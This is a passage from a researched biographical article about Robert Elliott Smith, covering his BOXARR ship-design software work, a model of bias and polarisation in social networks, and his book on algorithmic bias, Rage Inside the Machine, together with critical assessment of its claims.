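The team first planned to build a database and record the links between tasks in a dependency structure matrix, a grid that lists every task down the side and along the top, with a mark wherever one depends on another. The matrix is compact and easy for a computer to analyse, but most of the ship designers did not find it intuitive to fill in. Diagrams of boxes and arrows worked better, and the software, then called Plexus, could turn them into matrices.

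Each workshop split into three to five groups of around 20 people. Each group was responsible for part of the ship, and together they built a shared model over a network. The organisers limited the groups to four kinds of action: review or set requirements, define something, assess it, and report or circulate the result. They also set standard terms for how detailed a piece of information had to be, so an early sketch of the hull could no longer have the same name as a drawing ready for the shipyard.

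Cooper and colleagues reported responses from strongly positive to strongly negative, with the most success after the switch to diagrams. They were only "nearing the point" of using the model on real ship designs, so the paper has no figures for time or money saved. It also describes Plexus favourably, and Smith was writing as a member of the company that sold it. The paper is good evidence that the Navy used the software to record what its experts knew, but not that ships became cheaper or were delivered sooner.

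Smith's job title at the company changed from chief science officer to chief technology officer, probably between 2016 and 2020. He used the earlier title in *New paper on BOXARR in System Engineering*, a blog post about a 2016 paper on the software's use in complex systems engineering, where he also mentioned using the software to map the ideas in his forthcoming book. The 2020 festival biography lists him as chief technology officer. The Small Business Advocate's undated page also gives that title in the present tense, but Speakers Associates' recent profile does not mention BOXARR.

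### Clients and Digital Catapult

SETsquared's *Interdependent Systems Management (ISM)*, a promotional profile, lists Airbus, Boeing, Raytheon, Rolls-Royce, Siemens and the US Navy as the company's customers, but the published record covers fewer of them. The ship-design paper documents the Navy's use in detail. The other companies may well be customers, but the list doesn't show whether one team tried the software for a month or a whole division relied on it.

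Speakers Associates credits Smith with building and deploying AI inside organisations including the Bank of England and the UK Competition and Markets Authority, a claim that needs similar care. The working paper confirms that he did research with Bank staff, using the Bank's internal commentary, but it presents a method that needed further testing, not a system in use. None of his publications mentions the Competition and Markets Authority in its title, although consultancy often leaves no public record.

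Smith later joined Digital Catapult, the British innovation centre, as director of technology for AI and data science. The 2020 festival biography does not mention the post, so he probably started that year or later. By late 2026, Speakers Associates was calling him a former director. According to Digital Catapult's staff page, he oversaw the AI and machine learning team and Machine Intelligence Garage, a programme for start-ups. He also oversaw an ethics committee, set up in 2018, that advised organisations working with the centre on developing and using AI responsibly. In the announcement of his appointment, Smith said he wanted to create "more AI for good", and singled out the centre's attention to ethics in real applications.

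## How Smith came to write about algorithmic bias

In October 2014, while he was researching uncertainty and financial sentiment, Smith uploaded two photographs from a holiday in France to Google+, Google's social network at the time. His father-in-law had taken them in a Normandy bistro, in a burst of twelve, by holding the button down too long. AutoAwesome, a feature that automatically edited uploaded photographs, combined the two into a third picture in which Smith and his wife were both smiling their best, though they had never done so at the same moment.

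Smith described the episode in a blog post, which the photography site PetaPixel reprinted as *It's Official*. He wrote that he was "a bit creeped out" because an algorithm had created a human moment without prompting from its designers or the owner of the photographs.

His friend Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology writer, was less impressed. Doctorow told him over lunch that cameras have always constructed their images. White balance, a camera's correction of colour, shows light differently from how any eye sees it. Some webcams had been built on such narrow assumptions that they failed to detect people who weren't white. Smith also didn't know the engineers who had programmed his camera any better than he knew Google's.

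Smith accepted most of this. All histories are fictions, he wrote, and those that involve machines are "machine-biased fictions". But he thought a smile was different because it stands for a feeling. He imagined software making Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin grin at the same time at a summit on Ukraine, or a jury judging a husband's concern for his missing wife from a picture that an algorithm had altered without anyone in court knowing. By Smith's account, Doctorow agreed that degrees matter. In his own version, Boing Boing's *How AIs are rewriting photographic history*, Doctorow quotes the Obama example but still takes the main lesson to be that photographs were never neutral.

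Smith's distinction holds up because AutoAwesome changed the record of who did what at the same time, and not really because of the smiles. Correcting a photograph's colour leaves that record intact.

The post contains little about prejudice, and its one example of racial bias, the webcams, was Doctorow's. Smith's own point was that software can produce a result nobody chose, and he later made a similar argument about bigotry.

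The story reached a wider audience in July 2018, when Harper's Magazine (2018) ran the writer and artist James Bridle's essay "Known Unknowns". Bridle described a neural network that generates new images of smiling men, then turned to Smith's experience, calling the process in smartphones "similar". The comparison is loose, since AutoAwesome had merged two real photographs.

### Evidence and public talks

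The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into algorithms in decision-making in February 2017. In a blog post, *UK Parliament considers what the A.I.s are up to*, Smith said he and many colleagues had contributed comments to UCL's evidence. His comments can't be distinguished from theirs. He later dated the contribution to 2015, which must be a mistake because the inquiry did not yet exist. An early general election ended the inquiry that spring, but a new committee resumed it. UK Parliament's *Algorithms in decision-making* lists evidence from UCL in both rounds, and Smith's post refers to the first round.

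That July he gave a talk called "The Banality of A.I." at a festival at the Jodrell Bank observatory. The title echoes "the banality of evil", Hannah Arendt's phrase for the harm that unthinking officials can do without malice.

Smith stated his book's argument more clearly when he announced an October talk at an evening called "Is Tech a Feminist Issue". He wrote that algorithms have hidden biases about gender, race and religion, and that these biases come from the history of science. He was fairly hopeful, because although algorithms spread such biases worldwide and very fast, this also makes the biases obvious, which might help to end them.

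In a book review he posted a few months later, Smith connected this to his work on uncertainty. He wrote that Gerolamo Cardano's invention of probability in 1564 had led to a "misplaced and arrogant belief" that algorithms can capture uncertainty. He hoped to describe in his own writing how the invention had also led to eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children, and eventually to algorithmic bias online.

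In April 2018 he joined a panel on how technology changes people. Around the same time he attacked a BBC video that explained phone addiction through brain chemicals such as dopamine. He doubted that app designers had done any neuroscience, and he objected to the idea that people are as simple to manipulate as machines. Smith blamed a society in which "we are treated like automata, so we act like automata". That September he previewed the book at a festival in Portmeirion, Wales. His announcement ended with the protest "I am not a number, I am a free man!" from the hero of *The Prisoner*, a television series set there.

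### A model of polarisation

Smith was also working with Orowa Sikder, Pierpaolo Vivo and Giacomo Livan on how opinions spread online. They posted an early version of their model in August 2018 in *When facts fail* (Sikder, Smith and colleagues, 2018). The final version is in *A minimalistic model of bias, polarization and misinformation in social networks* (Sikder, Smith and colleagues, 2020).

The model has four rules:

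1. Each person receives one report about a question with a right answer. The report is more likely to be right than wrong.
2. At every step, everyone passes all the reports they hold to all their contacts.
3. Each person believes whichever side has more reports, and counts repeated copies of the same report as separate evidence.
4. Most people accept every report. Biased people replace a fixed share of the reports they disagree with, on average, with ones that support their current view, and pass those on.

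The replacement can represent a person looking for more like-minded sources or a personalised feed filtering what they see. Biased people can still change their minds if enough contrary reports reach them.

When nobody is biased, the whole network settles on the side that the first reports favoured. When a minority is biased, its members keep adding new reports on their own side, and these eventually far outnumber the copies of the original ones. In the long run, the balance of information depends entirely on which views the biased people end up with.

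Suppose a network has 1,000 people with eight contacts each, every first report has a 53 per cent chance of being right, and biased people replace every report they disagree with. The model's formulas then give these approximate averages for everyone else.

| Share of people who are biased | Share of the others who end up right |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 2% | 60% |
| 9% | 66% |
| 40% | 60% |

Even 20 biased people do great damage, because chance can easily tip such a small group to the wrong side. A larger biased group is more likely to reflect the first reports, so accuracy initially improves as the group grows. But more biased people also create more echo chambers, which in this model are clusters of unbiased people whose only outside contacts are biased. Once more than about 9 per cent of people are biased, the harm from echo chambers outweighs the benefit of a larger group.

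Sikder and colleagues concluded that some bias can improve accuracy. The table shows that this benefit is limited, since accuracy is higher with a moderate amount of bias than with a small amount, but far higher with none.

Weak bias poses a different danger, because it can make one view almost disappear. If biased people replace more than half of the reports that contradict their view, they never change sides, so both views survive. If they replace only a tenth, a camp that starts with more than about 56 per cent of the biased people converts the others. The reports can therefore lose their variety, much as a genetic algorithm's population does.

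More contacts help, because information can then get around the biased people. If everyone in the example had 32 contacts instead of eight, and 9 per cent were biased, about 69 per cent would end up right.

The researchers also compared the model with American county data from 2016 on belief in global warming. They used how often people discussed the climate with friends and family as a measure of contacts, and broadband access, adjusted for its effect on contacts, as a proxy for bias. As the model predicts, more people accepted that global warming was happening where discussion was more common, and fewer where broadband was more common. The analysis accounted for 65 per cent of the variation between counties, but it also included income, age and education, so the figure doesn't measure how well the model itself performs. Broadband is also a very indirect measure of bias. Sikder and colleagues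 called the test an initial exploration and said a full test would need an experiment.

Smith drew practical advice from this work before any of it was public. In *Save the World With the New Facebook T&Cs*, a post from spring or early summer 2018, he urged readers to refuse every data setting they could, covering religious and political views, the gender of preferred partners, targeted advertising and face recognition. He cited unpublished research led by one of his students, almost certainly on this model, and said it implied the best way to fight echo chambers was to share more diverse information with everyone.

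The model supports the general principle better than the specific advice. Wider sharing helps at every level of bias in the table. Refusing personalisation would help greatly if it removed bias altogether, but removing only some of the bias could reduce accuracy. In the example, cutting the biased share from 40 per cent to 9 per cent improves accuracy, but a further cut to 2 per cent lowers it. The model also can't show whether these particular settings had much effect on the news people saw.

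### *Rage Inside the Machine*

Bloomsbury published *Rage Inside the Machine* in Britain in June 2019 and in the United States that August. The book combines memoir with a history of probability, evolutionary theory and computing. Smith grew up in Alabama while school districts were busing children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to end racial segregation, and his WOMADelaide festival biography says this experience informs his view of algorithmic bias. Doctorow's review (2019) describes the memoir as an account of growing up white in a place where racial prejudice was common.

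Smith's central claim goes beyond the usual criticism of biased software. In early 2019 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that algorithms automate the assumptions of the people who make them. Smith agreed, but wrote that the danger also lay in "the inherent way that algorithms simplify and categorise people". In another post, he argued that prejudging people requires first reducing them to categories and quantities. The techniques that scientists once used to do this are the direct ancestors of those in today's algorithms. The description of his August 2019 Talks at Google appearance, *Rage Inside The Machine*, raises the question of whether the fault extends beyond prejudiced programmers or data to "something inherent in the technology itself".

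He also supported more familiar remedies. Before a talk at a girls' school in March 2019, he said that bringing women back into computing was vital to making it less prejudiced. Women's share of computer science graduates, he said, had fallen from around 40 per cent in the late 1980s to 18 per cent.

The history alone can't prove the claim. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistics of correlation and regression, but economists now use regression to detect discrimination in pay. Smith granted that such techniques had been valuable in social science when used cautiously.

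A harder objection is that all models and human judgements simplify. If simplifying were enough to make something prejudiced, a weather forecast would be prejudiced too. On this view, the harm comes from bad data and bad uses. The Institute of Mathematics and its Applications (IMA) took a similar position in evidence to the 2017 Commons inquiry, which James Davenport summarised in IMA's *The Debate about Algorithms*. Davenport wrote that people who fully understand an algorithm can say that it is no more biased than its data.

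Davenport's examples show how much the data and the way a program is used can explain. A program that predicts whether people will offend on bail learns from records of who was caught, which is not the same as who offended. In one American case, the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in prison, but the judge imposed two after looking at a computer's risk score that was officially only advice.

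But a decision can be unfair even when the data are accurate and the intentions are good. Suppose a lender finds, correctly, that 10 per cent of borrowers in one district fail to repay, and refuses everyone from districts where the rate is above 8 per cent. If 1,000 people from that district apply, the lender turns away about 900 who would have repaid. This is unfair to them because the lender judges them only by where they live.

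Two further points in Davenport's article support Smith. When an algorithm sorts people into a few categories, a tiny error in the input can change the answer for someone near a boundary. An algorithm that starts out unbiased can become biased when it uses factors that are unevenly distributed, and the bias can grow as it learns from new cases.

The lender could reduce the harm without giving up categories by looking at each applicant's income and payment history. How unfair a model is therefore depends on what it leaves out and what people use it to decide. Smith is right that simplification can be unfair even when the data are accurate, but these examples aren't enough to support the stronger claim that something inherent in the technology makes it prejudiced.

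Smith wrote that engineers can exercise caution by building algorithms that promote "true diversity instead of polarization" and that adapt instead of rigidly optimising. In his review, Doctorow traces this idea to Smith's work on genetic algorithms, which he credits with showing that diversity is "always more robust than monoculture". "Always" is too strong, because diversity helps mainly when conditions change or when no single answer suits every case.

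How this would work is clearest for a news feed, which could show people a wider range of sources. It is much less clear for bail or a loan, where each person needs a single decision. Comparing several models' answers might reveal doubtful cases, but someone would still have to choose an answer.

Doctorow called the book an "insightful, brilliant critique". He particularly liked its argument that companies find it easier to make people predictable than to build systems that can cope with them. He was not a neutral reviewer, as he was a friend and had been part of the story since 2014. Another friend recommended the book on BookDNA, and it was shortlisted in the specialist category of the UK Business Book Awards.

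Walid Magdy reviewed Smith's book for *Genetic Programming and Evolvable Machines*, a journal in Smith's own field (Magdy, 2022, *Robert Elliott Smith*). He had expected a technical book and found a mixture of history, philosophy, economics and personal stories. He judged about 80 per cent of it easy for non-experts and thought they could skip the rest. He agreed with Smith that words such as "intelligence" and "learning" mean different things for machines and for people, and that AI was far from replicating human intelligence. The review is warm throughout and doesn't address the objection that all models simplify.

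Readers of advance copies on NetGalley had more mixed opinions. One called the book's view of data analytics "proto-dystopian" and thought it gave too much weight to technology's unintended evils, but didn't think Smith was wrong. Others found the mathematics confusing or gave up because of typing errors in the uncorrected proof, which have little bearing on the argument.

### Later work and the limits of AI

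When Digital Catapult announced Smith's appointment in August 2021, he was already a founding trustee of We and AI, a British non-profit founded in 2020 that campaigns for public education about AI and runs a free library of more realistic images of it. The Australia Institute also lists him, alongside academics, journalists and campaigners, as a contributor to *The Public Square Project* (Lewis and Guiao, 2021), an essay collection that Melbourne University Press published that November. Facebook had blocked news for Australian users earlier that year, and the book is about finding online spaces that would serve the public interest instead of only making money.

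Smith made his bluntest statement about AI's limits earlier, after debating the subject in London in February 2017 with Arthur I. Miller, who believes that computers will one day be artists, and the sociologist Steve Fuller. He wrote that AI would probably never equal humans "in the ways that matter", but that AIs were "already our overlords". These views are compatible, because a system can have power over people without understanding them. Two years later he complained about an ill-chosen advertisement that an algorithm had placed in his wife's newspaper article on overtourism. He wrote that such algorithms "read" a text but do not understand it.

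The crashes of two Boeing 737 Max airliners gave him a much more serious example. Smith explained in *A.I.: Airplanes and Interdependencies* that Boeing had moved the engines forward and upward, which tended to push the nose up. To correct this, Boeing added software that could push the nose down on its own, using a single angle-of-attack sensor. The flight crew's manual did not describe the software. Smith considered it a simple form of AI and wrote that human insight would always be necessary to keep people safe. He also said that dependencies between people and software linked the book to his work at BOXARR. He did not assign a cause while the investigations continued. Investigators later found that false readings from the sensor had activated the software on both flights.

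In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, reported that the best public models succeeded about half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. AI had also proved long-open mathematical conjectures. Smith's post did not define "the ways that matter". His prediction now looks wrong if they include intellectual work, but if he meant feeling or understanding, these achievements don't show whether he was right.

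Speakers Associates now lists generative AI and AI ethics among Smith's speaking themes, but the list doesn't show what he thinks of recent language models. A different Rob Smith wrote the books on "Artificial Superintelligence", so they aren't evidence of his views either.
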